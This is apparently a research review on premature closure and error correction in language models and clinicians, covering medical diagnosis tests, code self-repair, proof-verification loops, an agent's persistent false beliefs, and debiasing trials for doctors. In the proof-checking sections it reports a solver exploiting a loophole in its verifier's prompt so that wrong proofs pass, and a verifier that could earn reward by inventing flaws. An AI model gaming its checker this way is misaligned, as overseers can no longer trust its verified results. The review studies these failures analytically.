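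In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) use "premature closure" more broadly, to mean any commitment to an answer when the safer response would be to ask for more information, decline or send the patient to a doctor. The failure takes different forms in exam questions and in conversations with patients, so they measured it differently in each.

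Five models were told they could decline to answer exam questions from which the right option had been removed. They still picked one of the remaining options 55% to 81% of the time on 250 questions from MedQA, and 53% to 82% of the time on 245 from AfriMed-QA, another set of medical exam questions. The test measures reluctance to say that no answer fits. A model could consider every option carefully and still fail by choosing the least bad one. The models also received no further evidence, so the test can't show whether they would have kept an early answer after seeing more.

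The conversations are closer to the clinical meaning. Models gave inappropriate answers to 30% of 861 health questions, and to 78% of 191 questions that physicians had written to provoke unsafe advice. In one of the physicians' questions, a five-year-old had clear signs of appendicitis and the user asked for notes sending the child home. Four of the five models complied, though two of them mentioned the risk. The models answered inappropriately 73% to 96% of the time when a question lacked important context but sounded harmless, compared with 5% to 36% when the question sounded urgent.

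A prompt that encouraged caution lowered the average rate of invalid exam answers from about 70% to 48%. Grok 3 improved most, from 75% to 29% on MedQA, but it became less accurate on questions that did have a right answer. Handler and colleagues give good reason to expect a model to answer early in a staged test, but whether it then sticks to that answer would have to be tested separately.

### A second illness behind the first

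A correct first diagnosis can still do harm if the patient also has another condition. In *CLIMB*, Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) built artificial patients with one to four conditions and had six models interview them, asking up to 20 questions per interview. No model named the exact set of conditions in more than 10% of interviews.

To test for anchoring, the researchers had GPT-5.6 interview patients who each had two equally severe conditions. It interviewed each patient twice, starting with findings from a different condition each time. GPT-5.6 identified the condition whose findings came first about twice as often as the other. Each condition came first in one of the two interviews, so the difference can't be because one was harder to recognise.

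Anchoring may not be the whole explanation, though. The opening gave the model some findings for one condition, and the model had to ask for the rest. In a related test, Kesmen and colleagues opened the interview with symptoms that both conditions cause. The model found the second condition in 51% of these interviews, up from 37%, but named both conditions in only 32%, up from 27%.

Making GPT-5.6 keep asking questions didn't help, because the additional questions mostly led it to add wrong diagnoses. After 20 questions, its working diagnoses included an average of 1.3 correct ones for patients with two conditions and 1.9 for patients with four. Accuracy was low even with the complete record. On one of the two sets of cases, the model named the exact pair of conditions for 10% of patients when it could read everything, compared with 6% when it had to ask questions.

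A simple statistical classifier recovered 79% to 99% of the exact sets of conditions from the same records, so the records contained enough evidence to identify them. The classifier was presumably fitted to patients built in the same way, which is a large advantage. The scoring is also harsh. Even with the full record, GPT-5.6 got only 30% of single-condition patients exactly right. Models often found the right condition and then added others, so the overall scores don't separate missed illnesses from invented ones. The interviews with swapped openings are therefore much better evidence that the first diagnosis interferes with the second.

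### A colleague's wrong diagnosis

In the tests described so far, the model made the early diagnosis itself, but in diagnostic momentum that diagnosis comes from someone else. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) ran a test similar to the Swiss trial on AI systems. They used 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 21 configurations of eight models. Each model diagnosed the cases both alone and after reading the reasoning of a clinician whose list of possible diagnoses left out the right one.

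When models could see the clinician's reasoning, they included the right diagnosis in their lists 5.4 percentage points less often on average. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points and Gemini 3 Pro essentially none. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points when it didn't reason before answering and between 1.7 and 4.4 when it did. The Swiss students lost 65 points, but they had to discover the evidence by asking questions, while the models had the whole case in writing and only had to include the right diagnosis somewhere in a list.

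Lopez and colleagues then had the clinician argue for the right diagnosis when the model had chosen a wrong one, and for a plausible wrong diagnosis when the model had chosen the right one.

| Model | Accepted a right correction | Gave up a right diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 99.6% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |
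| Qwen3-80B with reasoning | 12% | 7% |

GPT-4o agreed with almost anything. GPT-5 was much harder to mislead with reasoning enabled, but it also rejected nearly three quarters of valid corrections. In those cases an early error survived good criticism, which looks the same to an observer as justified firmness. The effect of giving reasons for a challenge differed between models. GPT-5 without reasoning abandoned a correct diagnosis more often when the challenge included reasons (46%) than when it was a bare assertion (17%), while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so more often after a bare assertion (74%, against 43% with reasons).

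A wrong opinion can also change a model's answer after it has given a diagnosis. *ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reused the 1,035 MINT cases without the answer options. Seven models gave a diagnosis after seeing all the evidence, then received the same wrong diagnosis from either "experienced clinicians" or medically untrained neighbours. Final accuracy was 4.6 to 38.2 points lower when the opinion came from clinicians than when it came from neighbours. GPT-5-mini, running at its lowest reasoning setting, abandoned 159 correct diagnoses after the clinicians' opinion and 20 after the neighbours' opinion. In 116 of the 159 cases it switched to a wrong diagnosis, usually the suggested one, and in the rest it declined to answer.

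A clinician who offers no new finding or argument shouldn't often outweigh a complete case file, though some of the gap is sensible because it is reasonable to trust a clinician more than a neighbour. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) describes similar losses in many models that diagnose well at first and then face pressure that brings no new evidence. The patient can have the same effect. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, an ordinary conversation changed the accuracy of six models by at most 6 points, but accuracy fell markedly when a simulated patient's thinking was biased.

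Fang and colleagues also tested models with descriptions of panels of five clinicians who disagreed. GPT-5-mini was right 62.4% of the time when one of the five supported the right diagnosis and 90.0% when four did. The experiment doesn't test whether a model would discount votes that merely repeated the first, as they largely do in diagnostic momentum.

*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) describes a test in which models summarised patients' notes to which unconfirmed diagnoses had been added. The models included many of these diagnoses in their summaries, but called them confirmed in at most 0.6% of the pairs examined. They did better than the clinicians in Newman-Toker's case, who gradually dropped the word "provisional". The qualification is worth keeping because, when Lopez and colleagues had the misleading clinician begin with "I am not confident in my reasoning", three models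 recovered the accuracy they had lost.

A single summary is only one handover, however. *Ask WhAI* (2025) comes slightly closer to a chain, since the order in which simulated specialists were consulted affected a simulated paediatrician's beliefs. None of these experiments passed one diagnosis through a series of models and measured whether confidence in it grew. The evidence on diagnostic momentum is therefore about as limited for models as for doctors.

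### Which errors new evidence dislodges

GPT-5-mini corrected 85% of its early errors in MINT, while the models in the blood cancer cases fully corrected 34%. The design of the tests helps explain the gap. In MINT, the model received evidence automatically, and the cases came from questions written to have one clear answer, which was listed among the options from the start. When Fang and colleagues removed the options, the average accuracy of seven models fell from 76.9% to 57.0%. The blood cancer cases had no answer options, and the model had to request each result and give a more precise answer every round.

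New evidence seems to correct an error most easily when it plainly contradicts the current diagnosis and the model can't overlook it. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, reports a similar pattern in 21 models. All reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when given all the relevant information, though they did badly at listing the possibilities earlier. The choice of evidence also matters. In *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026), evidence that researchers had ranked with hindsight raised the probability of the right diagnosis by about 30 percentage points within three steps, while evidence gathered without hindsight raised it more slowly.

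Errors of omission are harder to correct. A diagnosis of leukaemia is still correct when genetic results show which type it is, and a patient still has the first illness when signs of a second appear. The new evidence doesn't contradict the original diagnosis in either case, so a model that only checks whether its answer still fits will keep it.

An early diagnosis probably does the most damage by influencing which questions the model asks next. The answers then tend to concern the diagnosis it already has, and evidence it never requests can't correct the error. Asking more questions won't necessarily fix this, since GPT-5.6 asked extra questions and accumulated wrong diagnoses.

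The good results in MINT are weak support for self-critique loops because the models received new facts each time they had a chance to reconsider, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two. A useful control would give a model the same number of chances to revise without showing it anything new. If GPT-5-mini then corrected far fewer than 85% of its early errors, the new facts would explain most of its corrections in MINT.

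## Loops with tests, proof checkers and separate verifiers

Experiments on code come close to separating the value of new facts from the value of another chance to revise. *Reassessing One-Round Test-Time Refinement for Code Generation* (2026) took the first programs that seven models wrote for three Python benchmarks and had each model revise its own programs in two ways, both from the same starting point. In Self-Refine, the model criticised its code without running it. In Self-Debug, the model was shown the results of running its code. Self-Debug raised the score in 16 of the 21 model-benchmark combinations, by up to 9.57 percentage points, and never lowered it. Self-Refine lowered the score in 16 combinations, by up to 8.07 points, and raised it in four.

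Much of the difference between Self-Debug and Self-Refine came from programs that already worked. Self-Debug rarely broke them, while Self-Refine often broke more programs than it repaired. Test results let a loop avoid changing working programs, as oracle stopping does, but real users have access to test results and not to an oracle.

Tests can also keep an error from being corrected, as the *Reflexion* experiments showed. A model that misread the question about Maria's pens could easily write a test that checks for £15, and its program would pass.

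### Bugs that aren't there

*One Step Forward, Two Steps Back*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR conference on machine learning, describes how self-criticism damages working code. The critic reported flaws that didn't exist, and the model introduced real bugs while trying to fix them. Using a smaller, cheaper model as the critic made the damage worse and raised the total cost, because smaller critics kept the loop running for more rounds.

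Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, followed such loops for up to 100 rounds. They had two small models repeatedly look for and fix bugs in 40 human-written programs for each of 20 competitive programming problems. The models saw only the current program, not test results or earlier versions.

In runs that began with working programs, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite corrupted 29.3% of correct programs per round and corrected 6.2% of wrong ones when it made one small edit at a time. If those rates stayed constant, accuracy would eventually settle at about 17%. Rewriting the whole file did less harm. With that method, in runs that began with broken programs, the model corrected 10.1% of wrong programs per round and corrupted 7.3% of correct ones, an exception to the paper's general finding that corruption outpaces correction.

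In some runs, the model made a change, undid it and then made it again. In some of these cycles, the program alternated between working and broken. A model that can't see earlier versions of the program can't tell that it is repeating itself, so hiding old drafts has a drawback even if it prevents anchoring.

Wang-Lin and colleagues also found a pattern of activity inside the other model, Qwen2.5-7B, that tracked whether the model classified a program as buggy. When they suppressed the pattern, the model stopped editing, so it kept every working program but repaired none of the broken ones. The models that Zhang and colleagues trained to keep their answers behaved in much the same way.

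### Persistent failure and lack of ability

Many programs stay broken even when the model revises them using test results. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, an ICML 2026 paper, offers the best evidence on why. It tested GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four sets of programming problems, sampling several first attempts at each problem and letting the model revise the failed ones up to ten times. A failed attempt was 36 times more likely to be fixed if another first attempt at the same problem had passed.

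When every first attempt at a problem fails, the problem is probably too hard for the model, although the model can also fail a few attempts at a problem it sometimes solves. If the figure of 36 is a ratio of probabilities, fewer than 3% of the failures recovered on problems where every first attempt failed. A researcher who counted every surviving bug as entrenched could therefore be including mostly bugs from problems the model couldn't solve by any method.

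However, the ratio doesn't rule out entrenchment on the other problems, because it compares revisions on easier problems with revisions on harder ones, not with fresh attempts.

Better evidence of entrenchment comes from varying how much of the model's earlier work it could see. Among attempts that never recovered, about 38% repeated the same wrong program ten times when the model received only the critique, and about 49% did so when it received the full history. The full history didn't improve recovery overall, and on a set of competition problems it lowered recovery by 7.5 percentage points. Repetition alone is weak evidence, because a model might write the same wrong program every time it starts afresh. But that wouldn't explain why repetition was more common with the full history, or why recovery on the competition problems was lower.

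*Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) tested models that wrote programs to control a robot and tried again when the robot failed. Written reflection led to recovery in 56.0% of cases, fewer than writing a new program did. In another evaluation, editing the old program led to recovery in only 21.4% of cases, and edited programs differed less from the originals than new ones did. This looks like anchoring, but the editing condition changed the instructions as well as showing the old code, so the cause is unresolved.

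Information about the failure did help when the model wrote a new program. Across 354 initial failures, adding prepared guidance for the type of failure raised the rate of recovery within five tries by 18.1 points, compared with writing new programs without it. But the guidance had to fit the task. Advice to grip an object at its centre made the robot worse at a task that required gripping a nut by its rim.

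The type of bug also affects recovery. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) found that models usually fixed syntax errors and crashes quickly but had trouble with faulty logic. An error message often identifies the line that crashed, whereas a failed test may show only that the output is wrong. Reasoning models kept improving over the rounds, while the others levelled off early. Extra attempts occasionally help even a small model. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly failed the tests for one problem before solving it on its third repair, but it failed all five attempts at another.

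### Good advice that models don't use

A failed test gives little information about how to fix a program, so perhaps models need better feedback. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Feedback Friction* by giving a feedback model the right answer to each question, along with a full worked solution when one was available. When a solver model answered wrongly, the feedback model was meant to explain the mistake without revealing the answer, and a filter masked the final answer if it appeared in the feedback. The solver then tried again, with all its earlier answers and the feedback in view, for up to ten rounds.

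The solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking. They answered questions from nine sets covering mathematics, science and general knowledge. Scores rose quickly for two to four rounds, then more slowly. On AIME 2024, even the best solvers finished 15% to 25% below the score that Jiang and colleagues calculated the solvers would reach if they used all the good feedback, or roughly five to seven of the 30 questions. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the gap was 3% to 8%.

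Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME when a stronger model gave it detailed feedback, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. On GPQA, it reached 96.5% with detailed feedback and 85.9% without.

Each GPQA question has four options, so a solver that crossed off every rejected option would always find the right one by its fourth try. Even random guessing with no memory of earlier tries would find it within ten tries on about 94% of questions. Maverick, which had the lower of those GPQA scores, did worse than that even though it had access to its rejected answers. Lack of scientific knowledge can't explain this, because eliminating options requires none. Jiang and colleagues also noticed that models often stayed with one or two options on multiple-choice questions.

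Another AI model classified the questions that Claude never got right. It attributed 63% to 100% of them, depending on the question set, to "feedback resistance", meaning the feedback was clear and accurate but the solver still failed. However, this label describes an outcome, and a solver may understand good advice but be unable to carry it out. One task required multiplying numbers under unfamiliar base-16 rules, and no model exceeded 20% accuracy after ten rounds. Inability seems at least as likely as resistance to explain those failures.

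Jiang and colleagues looked for causes and mostly ruled them out. Solvers that were more confident in their first answers weren't harder to correct. Neither familiarity with the subject nor the number of reasoning steps a problem needed made a consistent difference. Different models got stuck on different questions, so the questions weren't uniquely difficult.

Making the solver's output more random barely helped. Sampling 25 answers and discarding any the solver had already tried helped more, though scores still fell short of the target. Repeating answers therefore explains part of the problem. The experiment had no clean restarts, so it can't show how much of the rest is entrenchment.

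### A proof-checking loop, step by step

The strongest evidence that long loops can work comes from mathematics. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a competition for school students, requires full proofs, so a loop can't succeed by guessing a number. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, used one publicly available model in every role, with no web search, code or other tools.

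1. The model writes a solution. The prompt asks for rigour and tells it to present a partial result if it can't find a complete one.
2. The model reviews and improves its solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly always used up its limit of 32,768 thinking tokens in the first step, so this step also gives it room to continue.
3. A verifier, which is the same model with a different prompt, receives the problem and the written solution. It checks every step and lists critical errors and gaps in the justification. The prompt forbids it to repair anything.
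4. The model may review this list and remove mistaken complaints.
5. The model revises the solution, and the new version goes back to the verifier.
6. The system accepts a solution that passes five checks, and abandons one that keeps having critical errors or major gaps.

Huang and Yang restarted the whole procedure from the beginning several times until it produced a solution. The verifier doesn't receive the thinking that led to the proof, so reasoning that the solver left out can't lead it to accept the proof.

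With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5, the procedure solved five of the six problems from the 2025 competition. When MathArena, an independent group, had each model write 32 solutions and pick its best, the models scored 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1%, respectively. MathArena also ran the procedure with Gemini on a university competition, where it scored 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for the model alone. These gains are much larger than most self-critique loops produce, but they come from the whole system, and the extra thinking time and fresh starts may account for a good part of them.

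No model solved the sixth problem, which was about covering a grid with tiles. Gemini's attempt assumed that every tile must lie entirely to the left or right of the uncovered squares. A tile can span both regions, so the rest of the proof depended on a false premise, just as Maria's £15 depended on one.

### Wrong proofs that pass every check

Huang and Yang write that their verifier seldom misses critical errors and that a few more runs would very likely catch any it did miss. They based this on experience and didn't measure it. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a later evaluation in which Luong and colleagues tested the procedure on 30 hard Olympiad-style problems. On 28 of them, the procedure produced a proof that received full marks from its own verifier five times in a row. Most of these proofs were completely wrong, and human experts gave the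 procedure an overall score of 24%.

Five passes would be strong evidence if the checks were independent, but here they were closer to the same check repeated. Revision can make this worse, because the solver keeps changing the proof until the verifier finds no more flaws, which leaves only flaws the verifier can't detect. A verifier could therefore be fairly reliable on first drafts but unreliable on the proofs that survive the loop. Dang and colleagues call the result a "cognitive well", in which the solver and the grader settle on the same wrong solution. They also found that the solver was exploiting a loophole in the verifier's prompt, so a better prompt might have prevented some of the failures.

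Their own system breaks up a proof before checking it again. It starts with about four proofs and accepts one that gets full marks in three separate gradings. If none does, the model identifies the unproved claims that a promising proof depends on. New instances of the model, which haven't seen the proof, then try both to prove and to disprove each claim. The results go to every solver in the next round except one, which starts from scratch.

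For Maria's pens, the claim might be that a customer can buy exactly 2.5 boxes from a shop that doesn't split them. The claim is obviously false when stated alone, but the error is easy to miss in the middle of a correct calculation.

The system scored 87.6% on the same 30 problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $9 per problem. With Claude 4.6 Opus, it scored 85.7%, compared with 23.8% for a single answer. An automatic grader with access to reference solutions gave most of these scores, and human experts broadly agreed with it on the two full runs they marked. But a single answer costs far less than the full procedure, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from testing claims out of context.

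### Better verifiers

Another approach is to train the verifier. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) noticed that a model that wrote and assessed a proof in the same reply tended to call it correct, even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They trained the verifier on proofs that mathematicians had scored 0, 0.5 or 1.

The verifier could earn its reward by giving a bad proof a low score and inventing the reasons. Shao and colleagues therefore trained another model, a meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported flaws were real. With this addition, the average quality of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The meta-verifier itself gave those ratings, so they may be somewhat generous.

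The researchers then trained the proof-writing model to assess its own work, and about a quarter of its reward depended on the quality of that assessment. The model could now get a higher reward for admitting a flaw than for falsely claiming success. In the final tests, one model wrote and checked all the proofs, so the verifier doesn't have to be a separate model if the proof writer has been trained to find its own mistakes.

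For the hardest problems, the system starts with 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times. In each round, it pairs each of the 64 best proofs with eight critiques, favouring those that found problems, and writes a new proof from every pair. It stops when a proof passes all 64 of its checks or after 16 rounds. Because the system keeps many proofs, one bad draft can't determine all the later ones.

Even 64 checks can catch only flaws that the verifier sometimes detects, so its training still matters for those it always misses. Human experts assessed the system's proofs and found that it solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition. When it failed to solve a problem, it usually identified real flaws in its own proof.

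Google DeepMind's Aletheia applies the same idea to research mathematics. A generator proposes a solution and a verifier checks it. According to a flowchart from Google DeepMind (2026), a correct solution becomes the final output, and one that needs minor fixes goes to a reviser. The loop repeats until the verifier approves a solution or the system reaches its attempt limit.

In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) say they separated checking from generation because the model then identified flaws it had missed while writing. They suggest it may miss them because training encourages models to bluff, or because a long reasoning trace acts as misleading support for a wrong answer. The second explanation closely matches what Cheng and colleagues found with wrong drafts, but the Aletheia experiments don't test it separately.

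Aletheia scored 93% on the 30 Olympiad-style problems. The same base model scored lower without the verification system, even with similar or greater compute. Aletheia can also report failure instead of returning its last draft as an answer. On a set of PhD-level exercises, it returned solutions to fewer than 60% and got more than 82% of those right.

After Feng and colleagues trained the model to use web search, it rarely invented papers, but it still attributed results to real papers that didn't contain them. A reviewer who checked only whether the cited paper existed would miss these errors.

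Formal proof checkers are stricter. *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026) describes a project in which Gemini wrote a proof and Claude helped turn it into about 10,000 lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Neither persuasive wording nor repeated approval by a model affects whether Lean accepts a proof. But Lean checks only whether the proof establishes the statement it is given, not whether that statement fits the real problem. It would accept a proof that 30 pens at 50p each cost £15, and a person would still have to notice that the shop doesn't sell single pens.

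Review by a language model offers no such guarantee, even when several agents share the work. *Turing Agent* (2026) describes two systems, Danus and Ansatz, that store intermediate claims for later use after a language model has reviewed them. A false claim that passes review could mislead every agent that builds on it.

### A false belief in an agent's notes

Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) documents false beliefs that persisted in an agent playing *Pokémon Blue*. Joel Zhang, an independent developer, built the agent around Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every 100 turns, it replaced its record of recent actions with a summary, and every 1,000 turns it compressed the summaries. It also kept a list of goals. Every 25 turns, another instance of Gemini read the same material, criticised the agent's play and tried to point out hallucinations.

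In the game, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes, the player must bring him an item called Tea, which doesn't exist in the original. Gemini decided several times that it needed the Tea, and spent many hours looking for it or trying to give it to the guard.

Google's researchers call the general problem "context poisoning". Once false information had entered the goals and summaries, it could take a very long time to remove, and the agent kept pursuing impossible or irrelevant goals. The researchers blame some of these fixations on the critic. The critic read the same notes as the player, so a false goal could mislead both.

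The game provided outside feedback throughout, but it didn't clearly contradict the belief. An agent that thinks the Tea is hidden somewhere can take each failed search to mean that it's somewhere else. Feedback worked better when Gemini got trapped on a road with no ordinary way out. It tried walking, digging and an escape rope, which all visibly failed, and after four hours it thought of flying to another town.

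A case report like this can show that a false belief survived in a real system despite a critic and constant feedback, but not how often this happens or how much the notes contributed. The idea of the Tea came from Gemini's knowledge of the remakes, so a clean restart might have produced it again. In a second run, the model was prompted to play as a complete newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game. Several hallucinations didn't return, though the instruction may also have suppressed useful knowledge. The early play is also hard to interpret because Zhang was still adjusting the system during the game, as *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* points out.

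Researchers could use a saved game to run a proper experiment. They could load a point when the agent was looking for the Tea and run several copies, some with the original notes and some with the false entries deleted. The difference between the two groups would show how much the false entries were prolonging the error.

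## Trials of second looks and forced alternatives in people

Unlike a false entry in an agent's notes, a wrong diagnosis can't simply be deleted from a doctor's memory, so remedies for doctors try to change how they review a diagnosis they already have in mind. Four of these remedies are often called "reflection" or "debiasing", although they ask doctors to do quite different things. In a plain second look, doctors reconsider the case however they like. Bias teaching explains errors such as premature closure in advance, in the hope that doctors will catch themselves making them. Forced alternatives require doctors to name rival diagnoses. Structured reflection also requires them to go through the evidence for and against each diagnosis before choosing one.

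### A plain second look

Researchers at McMaster University in Canada asked 47 residents (qualified doctors in specialist training) to diagnose 16 written cases quickly. They then told the residents to reconsider all the evidence carefully and either keep or change each diagnosis. The residents changed only 60 of 745 diagnoses, and the number of fully correct ones rose from 309 to 322. They spent an average of 97 seconds on each case the first time and 17 seconds the second time.

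This second look did very little but was fairly safe. The residents changed only six diagnoses that had been fully correct, so the corruption rate was at most 2%. The correction rate was 3% to 4%. The diagnoses they changed had been much less accurate than the ones they kept, which suggests they had some sense of where they might be wrong. Residents also seem to have this sense in examinations. On a test with 80 diagnosis questions, they changed 12% of their answers on average, and changes from wrong to right were almost twice as common as the reverse.

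*Think Twice*, by Mamede, Hautz and colleagues, tested whether doctors would do better if they had to look for something in particular. The participants were 167 physicians who had just sat the 2018 Swiss examination in internal medicine. For each of eight difficult cases, they wrote down a diagnosis as quickly as possible and then saw the case again. One group only had to give a final diagnosis. The other groups first had to write down findings that supported their original diagnosis, findings that contradicted it, or both.

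| Task on the second look | First accuracy (0 to 1) | Final accuracy | Seconds on second look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis only | 0.21 | 0.23 | 79 |
| Findings for the first diagnosis | 0.24 | 0.31 | 108 |
| Findings against it | 0.22 | 0.26 | 117 |
| Findings for and against it | 0.19 | 0.25 | 129 |

Overall accuracy rose from 0.22 to 0.26, and the groups didn't differ significantly. It rose most in the group that looked only for supporting evidence. That may be chance, but it fits poorly with the idea that doctors go wrong mainly by ignoring contrary evidence. Returning to the findings may be enough for some doctors to notice what they missed. None of the groups had to name another diagnosis, so the trial doesn't test forced alternatives.

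### Teaching doctors to recognise biases

In *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues tested a 90-minute seminar that taught final-year medical students cognitive forcing strategies, which are deliberate routines for noticing and countering a likely bias. The seminar covered two biases: stopping the search after finding one problem, and choosing a common diagnosis because it comes easily to mind. More than three weeks later, the researchers compared 145 students who had attended with 46 who hadn't.

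Some test cases had two diagnoses, such as a broken hand bone and a dislocated finger. The trained students searched for the second one 52% of the time and the untrained students 48%. In cases with an uncommon diagnosis, both groups were right 45% of the time. The researchers also included cases with no second diagnosis, and in these 64% of the trained students and 77% of the untrained ones reported one anyway. Encouraging these students to search harder would probably have produced more false findings as well as more true ones.

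The trial can't rule out a small benefit because it could reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more. The researchers also allocated students by the date of their emergency medicine rotation, not at random. *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences* cites some evidence of a benefit from an experiment by Chew and colleagues, also not randomised, in which final-year students who had learned about biases did better than a control group.

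The balance of the evidence is still against teaching doctors about biases. In their 2016 review, *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning*, Norman, Mamede, Sherbino and others concluded that it doesn't reduce errors, while teaching that reorganises doctors' knowledge has small but consistent benefits. Norman adds in his 2026 commentary that reviewers don't agree on which biases are present in a case. It therefore seems optimistic to expect a doctor to spot a bias while it is happening.

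### Considering the opposite

General warnings don't work well in psychology experiments either. In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave students with strong views for or against the death penalty two studies to read, one suggesting it deterred murder and one suggesting it didn't. People in this position usually find more fault with the study they dislike and come away more convinced than before. Telling the students to be as objective as a judge or juror made little difference. It worked much better to have them ask themselves whether they would have rated the same study as highly, or as harshly, if its results had come out the other way.

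A second experiment looked at how people gather evidence. People trying to find out whether someone is an extravert tend to ask about extraverted behaviour. Thinking about the opposite personality led them to choose more balanced questions. This may be the more important result for medicine, because the participants misled in the Swiss heart attack trial mostly failed to ask the questions that would have corrected them.

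Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer applied the same idea to anchoring in 2000. They took an old car to German mechanics and dealers, mentioned a price of either 2,800 or 5,000 marks, and asked what the car was worth. The experts gave higher values after hearing the higher price. The gap was smaller, though still present, among those who first had to give reasons against the price they had heard. Mussweiler and colleagues think a high price makes people think of the car's good features, and that asking for objections reminds them of flaws such as rust and worn tyres.

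People who explain why an event might turn out a certain way tend to think that outcome more likely afterwards. In experiments from 1995, Edward Hirt and Keith Markman found that explaining a second outcome reduced this effect, even when the second wasn't the opposite of the first. But the second outcome had to be plausible. This is useful for diagnosis, where there are usually several alternatives and no obvious opposite. A doctor who adds an absurd alternative to satisfy a rule probably gains nothing from it.

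Martínez and Martínez suggest matching the remedy to the bias. They recommend delays and several starting hypotheses to counter anchoring, and a deliberate search for contrary evidence to counter confirmation bias. This is sensible in theory, but *Think Twice* found no advantage in asking only for contrary evidence, and a doctor rarely knows which bias to correct.

### Why asking for many alternatives can backfire

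Asking people for many alternatives can bias their judgment more than asking for a few, as Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker showed in 2002. They studied hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was predictable once we know what it was. Participants learned how a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal had ended, then listed either two or ten ways it might have ended differently. Those asked to list ten showed more hindsight bias than those asked for two.

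Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018), in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, explain how the same thing could happen to a doctor who struggles to think of alternatives. She may conclude that there aren't many good ones and become more confident in her original diagnosis. Suppose she suspects vasculitis but quickly thinks of a tumour and an infection, which both give her reason to doubt it. If she then has to list eight more alternatives on a form and gets stuck after one, she might take the difficulty as a sign that vasculitis was right.

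A list of alternatives affects people through both its content and how hard it was to write. Sanna and colleagues separated these effects in a second experiment. All participants listed the same number of thoughts, but some furrowed their brows while doing so, which makes a task feel harder. Among people listing alternatives, brow-furrowing increased hindsight bias.

Lambe and colleagues tested whether asking for many alternatives backfires in diagnosis. They gave four written cases to 186 medical students in Dublin. A control group wrote down a first impression. The others gave a first diagnosis, listed evidence for and against it, did the same for either two or six alternatives, and then made a final choice. Confidence in the first diagnosis barely changed whether students were asked for two alternatives or six, so there was no sign of a backfire. But the students asked for six produced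 only three on average, so the task may not have been hard enough to cause one.

The accuracy results are more interesting:

| Group | First diagnosis right | Final diagnosis right | Right diagnosis among those listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First impression only | 47% | 47% | 47% |
| Two alternatives | 49% | 42% | 70% |
| Six alternatives | 45% | 41% | 72% |

The final diagnoses were no better than first impressions, even though the students who listed alternatives had written down the right diagnosis in about 70% of cases. In more than a quarter of cases, they listed the right diagnosis but chose another. They needed more help choosing between alternatives than thinking of them, and asking for six instead of two didn't make them noticeably more likely to list the right diagnosis.

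A checklist spares doctors from having to think up alternatives, so it should at least avoid the problem Sanna found. Some checklists list possible diseases, while others ask questions. The TWED checklist, described in *Toward Safer Diagnoses*, prompts doctors to consider threats to the patient, other possible diagnoses, whether the evidence is sufficient, and factors that might be influencing their judgement. Results have been mixed. Two cardiology trials covered by *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors* found that checklists improved accuracy, but a symptom checklist in another trial did no better than usual care.

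Considering alternatives may help more before a doctor has collected all the evidence. *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* cites research in which family doctors who thought of several hypotheses early asked their patients more questions. Lambe's trial couldn't show this benefit because the students had all the findings from the start.

### Weighing the evidence for each diagnosis

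In structured reflection, a doctor first commits to a diagnosis, then returns to the case and writes down the findings that support it, those that contradict it, and those that should be present but aren't. The doctor then names some alternative diagnoses, does the same for each, ranks all the diagnoses, and chooses one.

Mamede's group tested this kind of reflection in *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010). Thirty-six residents in Rotterdam first evaluated the diagnoses of six cases, then quickly diagnosed eight new ones, four of which resembled the earlier cases but had different causes. Second-year residents scored 1.55 out of 4 on the lookalikes and 2.19 on the others, so the earlier cases seem to have misled them. When they reflected on the lookalikes, their score rose to 2.03, closing about three quarters of the gap.

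First-year residents improved too, from 2.03 to 2.31. But the earlier cases hadn't misled them, since they had done better on the lookalikes than on the other cases. Reflection must therefore do something besides remove this bias. It may simply give people more time, as *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* points out about a related experiment. All the residents reflected, so there was no comparison group that just took a second look.

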